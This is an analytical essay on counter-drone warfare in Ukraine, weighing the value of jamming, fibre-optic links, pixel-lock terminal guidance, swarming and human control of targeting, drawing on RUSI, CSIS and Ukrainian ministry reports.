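*Protecting the Force* is a proposal for NATO armies, especially Britain's, not a description of what Ukraine has. Watling and Bronk start from the view that no single countermeasure works against every drone. They would give each level of an army equipment it can operate without neglecting its main job.

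| Level | Main tasks against drones |
|---|---|
| Platoon | Detect drones, jam them in self-defence, and shoot with guns already on its vehicles |
| Company | Identify drones with microphones, cameras and other sensors that do not transmit |
| Battalion | Update the platoons' jammers, and hunt drones with anti-aircraft guns and interceptor drones |
| Brigade | Jam at longer range, coordinate frequencies, and use lasers or microwaves against higher-flying reconnaissance drones |
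| Division | Combine reports into one picture of the air, and protect important sites from mass attacks |

Jamming's main purpose in this scheme is to leave fewer drones for gunners to shoot down, since their ammunition is limited and a large enough attack can overwhelm them. An enemy who wants to get past the jammers has to buy better radios and antennas, and so can afford fewer drones. These improvements do not protect a drone from gunfire, so jamming can make the guns more effective even when it brings down no drones itself.

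The layers can also work together for a few minutes. Watling and Sylvia describe one unit jamming a drone's commands, its neighbour jamming satellite navigation, and a more powerful system jamming the enemy's video receiver. This might give an interceptor time to arrive, or at least let the troops below hide their most important equipment.

### Jamming one's own side

Jammers are often closer to friendly receivers than to enemy ones, and because a signal weakens with the square of distance, they may disrupt friendly receivers more. In 2022 Russian systems affected Russian troops about as much as Ukrainian ones. A year later, Russian crews still attacked Ukrainian signals aggressively and made little effort to coordinate with other Russian units.

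Watling and Bronk have seen similar accidents themselves. During one exercise, a counter-drone system identified every soldier's personal radio as a drone and cut off a whole squadron's communications. During an operation, protection against drones disabled the system that showed friendly positions across a division's front, and the troops had to navigate by map.

Jamming can indirectly disrupt the side that uses it. Frequency-hopping radios have to change frequency at the same instant, and they often get the time from satellites. A headquarters that jams satellite navigation to protect itself from missiles may therefore put its own radios out of sync. The jamming can also disrupt the positioning of friendly guns. Watling found that even a single platoon of vehicles may have to coordinate its jammers with its own radios.

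Drones sharpen the conflict because each side wants to ground the other's drones while keeping its own video. According to Watling and Sylvia, both sides in Ukraine tend to reduce jamming for particular periods. Both also fly their drones on frequencies very close to the enemy's, so that neither can jam the other without disrupting its own video. Drone operations therefore become periodic. A commander may accept less protection from enemy drones for an hour to get video, or give up the video while troops cross open ground. Commanders can also leave a corridor with little jamming and send their own drones through it.

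How much jamming hurts the army that uses it depends on how that army fights. In 2022 Russia relied mainly on heavy fire from unguided shells, so jamming precision weapons hurt Ukraine more than Russia. Now that Russia also depends on large numbers of drones, indiscriminate jamming probably hurts its own forces more than it did then.

### Whether jamming still stops drones

The strongest claims for jamming rest on the steep losses of 2022, the collapse of Excalibur's accuracy, and Russia's investment in stopping drones. Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI: NATO should prioritise rapid expansion of C-UAS capabilities* quotes a RUSI report that calls Russia's counter-drone capabilities "the most formidable" in the world. If such defences can defeat most of a mass attack, an army that has bought drones instead of shells is in serious trouble.

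Watling and Bronk argue more modestly that jamming forces the enemy to use better drones and launch fewer of them, though they accept that drones can overcome it along much of the front. Later events mostly support them. Drones' estimated share of casualties rose steeply between 2022 and 2025, while jammers spread to small units. That rise would have been very unlikely if jamming could cripple mass drone attacks, though drones might have killed still more people without jamming.

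Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite Jajcay's records, in which jamming caused about 31% of FPV missions to fail, while 43% hit. If the jammed missions had succeeded as often as the rest, about 62% of all missions would have hit, and each hit would have taken an average of 1.6 drones instead of 2.3. At $500 a sortie, a rough estimate is that jamming raised the cost of a hit from about $800 to nearly $1,200.

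For a drone force with plenty of aircraft, that is more a nuisance than a defeat. The real effect of jamming was larger, because the calculation leaves out missions that the team declined to fly, some of them because of jamming. Jajcay's figures also describe only one team before mid-2025, and they cannot account for all of the 60–80% failure rate that RUSI reported for 2024.

Averages also hide sudden changes in how well jamming works. In 2024 Russia brought to an area near Pokrovsk hundreds of drone operators whose drones used a frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover. Several villages fell before the defenders adapted. A jammer can work well for weeks and then fail almost completely until someone updates it, which matters more to the troops it protects than its average success over a year.

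Evidence from Kostiuk and colleagues in 2026 suggests that jamming is increasingly ineffective against fibre-optic drones and drones that can steer themselves. They report that defenders are going back to physically intercepting drones. At one point they say that fibre-optic drones made the contest in electronic warfare obsolete, but this is hard to reconcile with their own description of that contest as continuous and driven by software. Watling's 2025 fieldwork also found that jamming could still effectively deny an area to radio-controlled FPVs.

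Russia is also weakening Ukrainian jamming by attacking electronic warfare equipment, which Kaushal and Cranny-Evans list among Rubicon's main targets. Jamming becomes less effective when the surviving equipment has to move back. By the inverse-square law, a jammer twice as far from a drone needs four times the power for the same effect, and the extra power makes it easier to find.

Detecting drones by their radio signals may remain useful longer than jamming them, at least against reconnaissance drones. A reconnaissance drone that navigates by itself still has to transmit if commanders want its pictures immediately. Defenders can use that signal to send an interceptor after it, even when jamming no longer turns it back. But a fibre-optic FPV's control link gives off no radio signal, so defenders need microphones, cameras or radar to detect it.

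## Whether drones should steer themselves when the radio link fails

Jamming tends to cut an FPV drone's radio link just as it nears its target. An army can try to keep the pilot in control by finding a gap in the jamming or by using a cable instead of radio. Or it can let the drone steer itself, for the last few seconds or for the whole flight. Watling has written about all these methods, and he is more sceptical than many observers about letting the drone steer itself.

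### Keeping the pilot in control

The simplest response to jamming is to wait until it stops. Bronk and Watling reported in 2024 that jamming made FPV drones unusable for large parts of the day, and that they worked mainly when the enemy took the risk of turning its jammers off. Waiting needs no extra equipment, but the target may have gone by the time the drone can fly.

Crews can also look for frequencies that the enemy has not jammed. Changing a cheap drone's control frequency for every flight gives it some protection, because the enemy has to find the new frequency before jamming it. Finding unjammed frequencies across a wide area is much more expensive. Bronk and Watling think that only satellites can map radio use in enough detail, and that only states can currently do this. Russia has a cheaper method for long-range attacks. Some of its Shahed-136 one-way attack drones send readings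 of radio activity back to the launch crew, who can plan a safer route for the next salvo.

An army can create a gap by destroying the jammers. Ukrainian assault units do this while they survey and isolate a sector, but each of those phases takes 24–48 hours. The method therefore suits a planned attack much better than a target that has just appeared.

Radio jamming cannot cut the link to a fibre-optic drone, so its pilot can keep a clear picture until impact, even when the drone drops behind a hill. In their February 2025 RUSI survey, Watling and Reynolds put the range of these drones at about 10 km and said they handle worse than radio-controlled FPVs and can snag their cables. At that range, a pilot 6 km behind the front could reach at most 4 km past it, and less if the drone had to fly around a wood. A longer spool extends the range, but its extra weight means the drone can carry less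 battery or warhead.

### Letting software steer the last few seconds

With pixel lock, the pilot flies until the target is visible in the video and then marks it. Software on the drone looks for the same patch of image in each new frame, measures how far the patch is from the centre, and turns the drone to correct the error. The camera and computer are on board, so the steering continues if the radio link fails.

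A drone may need to steer itself for only a few seconds after jamming cuts its radio link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200–300 m. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 m in about 11 seconds. A Ukrainian guidance kit called ZIR can lock on to a target from 1 km away, so at that speed the pilot has about 25 seconds to mark the target before the drone comes within range of the jammer.

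Pixel lock also stops the delay in the pilot's video from affecting the final approach. During a two-second delay, a truck driving at 60 km/h moves about 33 m, and the drone moves too. Operators told CSIS of delays of two to three seconds. This is hard to reconcile with Watling's view that an FPV pilot would probably crash with a two-second delay, unless the slow links were relayed or otherwise unusually poor. If so, pilots on slow links have much more to gain from pixel lock than pilots whose analogue video arrives almost at once.

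### How powered bombs find their way

A powered bomb has to steer itself for the whole flight, which is much harder. If it cannot use satellites, it normally uses inertial navigation, which needs a gyroscope, a precise clock, and instruments for airspeed and altitude. Small errors build up. If a drone flies 50 km at 150 km/h and its crosswind estimate is wrong by one metre per second, it will be 1.2 km off course after 20 minutes.

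The drone therefore has to check its position against something outside itself. It can follow the contours of the ground on a stored map, match its camera's view to mapped rivers, roads and forests, or take a position from the stars. Bronk and Watling point out that each method suits only certain missions. Following the contours does not work under low cloud or over flat or snow-covered ground, and star navigation needs a clear night and a fairly high flight path.

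These methods also tend to be accurate enough to bring a drone over its target but not to hit it. A radar or an image-recognition camera can guide the final dive, but every extra sensor makes the drone bigger, heavier and more expensive. Bronk and Watling warn that decoys and camouflage can fool image recognition unless a person or outside data helps it.

Navigation is probably only part of the reason for the low success rate Ukrainian units reported to Watling. Better software may also help a drone avoid air defences, but it cannot make up for a warhead too small for a bunker.

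### The case for more autonomy

Supporters of autonomy can cite Watling's own observation that Ukrainian operators find far more targets than they can hit. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Soldiers can learn to use the new systems in 30 minutes to a day. If all this is right, an army short of skilled pilots should put the software on every drone it can.

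The claimed increase depends heavily on which pilots are compared. CSIS also reports that highly skilled operators already succeed on 30–50% of missions without the software, so they have less to gain than beginners. Frontliner's *AI soldier*, a Ukrainian article, gives a rise from 30% to 80%, which has a higher starting point. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, and some of those manufacturers sell guidance systems.

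It is also difficult to check what happened after the link failed, particularly under heavy jamming, where targeting software matters most. In a 2024 interview in The Christian Science Monitor, Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, which makes such software, said the company could not always confirm strikes visually because of the heavy jamming around valuable targets.

Jajcay's records allow a rough check of the claim. His team's hit rate was 43%, and it lost roughly 31% of sorties to jamming. Even if pixel lock had saved all of those sorties, the hit rate would have risen only to about 74%. To reach 70–80% in those conditions, the software would have to work nearly every time or prevent many of the other failures, such as pilots' mistakes.

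Better organisation can produce gains as large as those claimed for software. In February 2024, Bronk and Watling saw Ukrainian General Staff data showing that dedicated drone formations had raised efficiency from 10% to as much as 70% on some kinds of mission. If the best units also receive the new guidance first, a simple comparison of hit rates will overstate the software's effect, because some of the difference will come from the units' skill.

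Few drones had such guidance when supporters first made these claims. CSIS says Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones built that year.

### Why pilots prefer live video

In February 2025 Watling and Reynolds listed terminal guidance among the improvements to FPV drones. Watling's account in October was much less encouraging. An experienced officer in a drone regiment told him that his pilots "would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed", and that it made them far less effective except against certain kinds of target. Watling presents this as the prevailing view among the operators he spoke to, but quotes only one.

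The exceptions are air defence systems, electronic warfare antennas and other drones, which all have fairly regular outlines. Software can probably follow an antenna or a drone against the sky more easily than a soldier in undergrowth or a vehicle under netting.

Small warheads may also explain the pilots' preference. According to Bronk and Watling, a light anti-tank charge has to hit the right part of a tank at a suitable angle, and a small fragmentation charge is effective against a vehicle only if it reaches a hatch, fuel tank or ammunition. ZIR is precise to about 90 cm, which is enough to hit a tank but not to hit a particular hatch. CSIS accepts that current systems will probably hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily its weakest point. A pilot with a clear picture can aim for that point, or fly around a screen and into the entrance of a dugout.

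Terminal guidance can still be valuable as a fallback, even if it hits less often than a pilot who can see. Suppose pixel lock hits 31% of the time, half the rate that Jajcay's team managed when jamming did not stop them. Using it on every sortie would lower the team's overall hit rate from 43% to 31%, but using it only when jamming cut the link would raise the rate to about 53%, provided the pilot marked the target in time. On these numbers, commanders are right to want pixel lock on the drone, even though pilots should avoid it when they have video.

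If pilots lose their video more often, as they may when Russian attacks push them further from the front, pixel lock could become more useful even without becoming more accurate.

### One operator for several drones

Autonomy might also let one person direct several drones. Richard Drake, a guest contributor, argues in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026) that human attention now limits how many drones an army can use. He wants operators to set tasks, such as searching an area or investigating a contact, while software handles the routes and keeps the drones out of each other's way. The operator would approve attacks and step in when the situation changed. Drake expects this to put fewer operators near the front and reduce the radio signals that reveal them.

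Bronk and Watling are more doubtful about the cost. They define a swarm as at least four drones that exchange data and coordinate their behaviour in flight. A civilian light show can use very simple drones because one ground station directs them all, but in a war the enemy would strike that station. Each drone in a military swarm therefore needs its own sensors, a powerful computer and a radio that resists jamming, so an army can afford fewer of them.

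They think swarming is most likely to be worth the money for overwhelming air defences, and probably only at the start of a campaign. Even for that purpose, a simpler method often works. Russia times its Shahed launches and plans their routes so that several arrive from different directions at almost the same time.

Jamming is a particular problem for Drake's model. If the operator has to approve every attack, each drone needs a working link when it finds a target. Supervising several drones saves the operator's attention, but the drones still need radio unless the software can attack without approval.

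Bronk and Watling see more promise in simpler cooperation between drones. One drone can fly high to relay signals to others below, and another can climb to replace it if the enemy shoots it down. The high drone might also fix its position by the stars and use that position to correct the others' inertial navigation.

### Whether the pilots' verdict still holds

Ukraine has adopted machine vision much more widely since Watling's 2025 fieldwork. In *Smart weapons*, published in August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that the country's forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and that more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants the technology on every drone at the front, but these counts do not show how close Ukraine is to that target.

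The software has probably improved too. In September 2026 the ministry and Brave1, its defence technology programme, tested drones that could find and strike moving ground targets on their own. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026) reports that six of the seven companies' systems passed. This is a meaningful result because moving targets are difficult for pilots as well as software. But passing the test doesn't show that the software can beat a skilled pilot who has good video, which is the comparison Watling's officer was making.

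The case for change is stronger for powered bombs. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the ministry described mid-range drones whose onboard computers help them navigate through jamming, get past air defences and distinguish real equipment from decoys. If the ministry is right, the new systems address at least two of the complaints Watling heard. His verdict on the low success rate of powered bombs is probably out of date for Ukraine's best models. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from autonomy, since Ukraine also has bigger warheads and uses Starlink to control some drones.

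Russia has been developing similar systems. Bronk and Watling noted in 2024 that its Lancet-3M could home in on a target by itself during the final dive. In May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. Ukraine cannot assume that it alone will have this technology, although the announcement is weak evidence of how well the Tyuvik performs.

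Sylvia gives the best recent reason for caution. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026), he argues that integrating data and command systems has mattered more to Ukraine's operations than AI or automation. He finds that Ukrainian drones often use machine vision to track objects or help with navigation, but rarely automate much else. He attributes this mainly to a shortage of reliable data, which arises because Ukraine's units and their technology are fairly decentralised.

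His example is Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that can in theory engage drones by itself, though crews rarely if ever use this mode. Technicians and users told Sylvia that it was immature and largely ineffective because the developers lacked good training data, so operators still control the turrets remotely. Like the pilots Watling describes, they prefer manual control when they have a working link.

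To try to fix the shortage, the ministry has given companies access to 5 million labelled battlefield frames. More than 100 companies can use a second platform for intercepting aerial targets. The software trained on the first collection detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in the army's video streams. That is very useful to an analyst watching many screens, but a drone using it to choose its own targets would miss a lot.

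The pilots' verdict probably still holds when a skilled pilot with clear video attacks an irregular or well-protected target. It was always weaker for beginners and pilots with poor links, and the 2026 systems have probably weakened it further. A trial in which the same crews attacked the same targets with and without pixel lock would settle much of the argument.

### Human control of targeting

With pixel lock, the pilot chooses the target. The ministry says a human operator also makes the final decision to attack when Ukrainian forces use its other AI systems, and CSIS reports that operators can override the software. But nobody can call off a drone after jamming has cut its link. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from 1 km away flies for 36 seconds before impact, which may be long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian to come close.

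In *Mass Precision Strike*, Bronk and Watling treat human control mainly as a question of safety and military effectiveness. They argue that autonomous weapons are less new than people suppose, because anti-tank mines and radar-homing missiles already attack without a person approving each target. They accept that drones raise harder safety problems because they can fly long distances in different directions. But they warn that promising to keep a "human in the loop" severely limits what drones can do, especially if the promise is part of a treaty or law, which is harder to change in wartime than a policy.

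This flexibility helps an army whose radio links are failing, but it also gives critics good reason to want a treaty. Governments will be most tempted to drop the rule when jamming is heavy and pilots are scarce, so a policy they can change at that point offers little protection.
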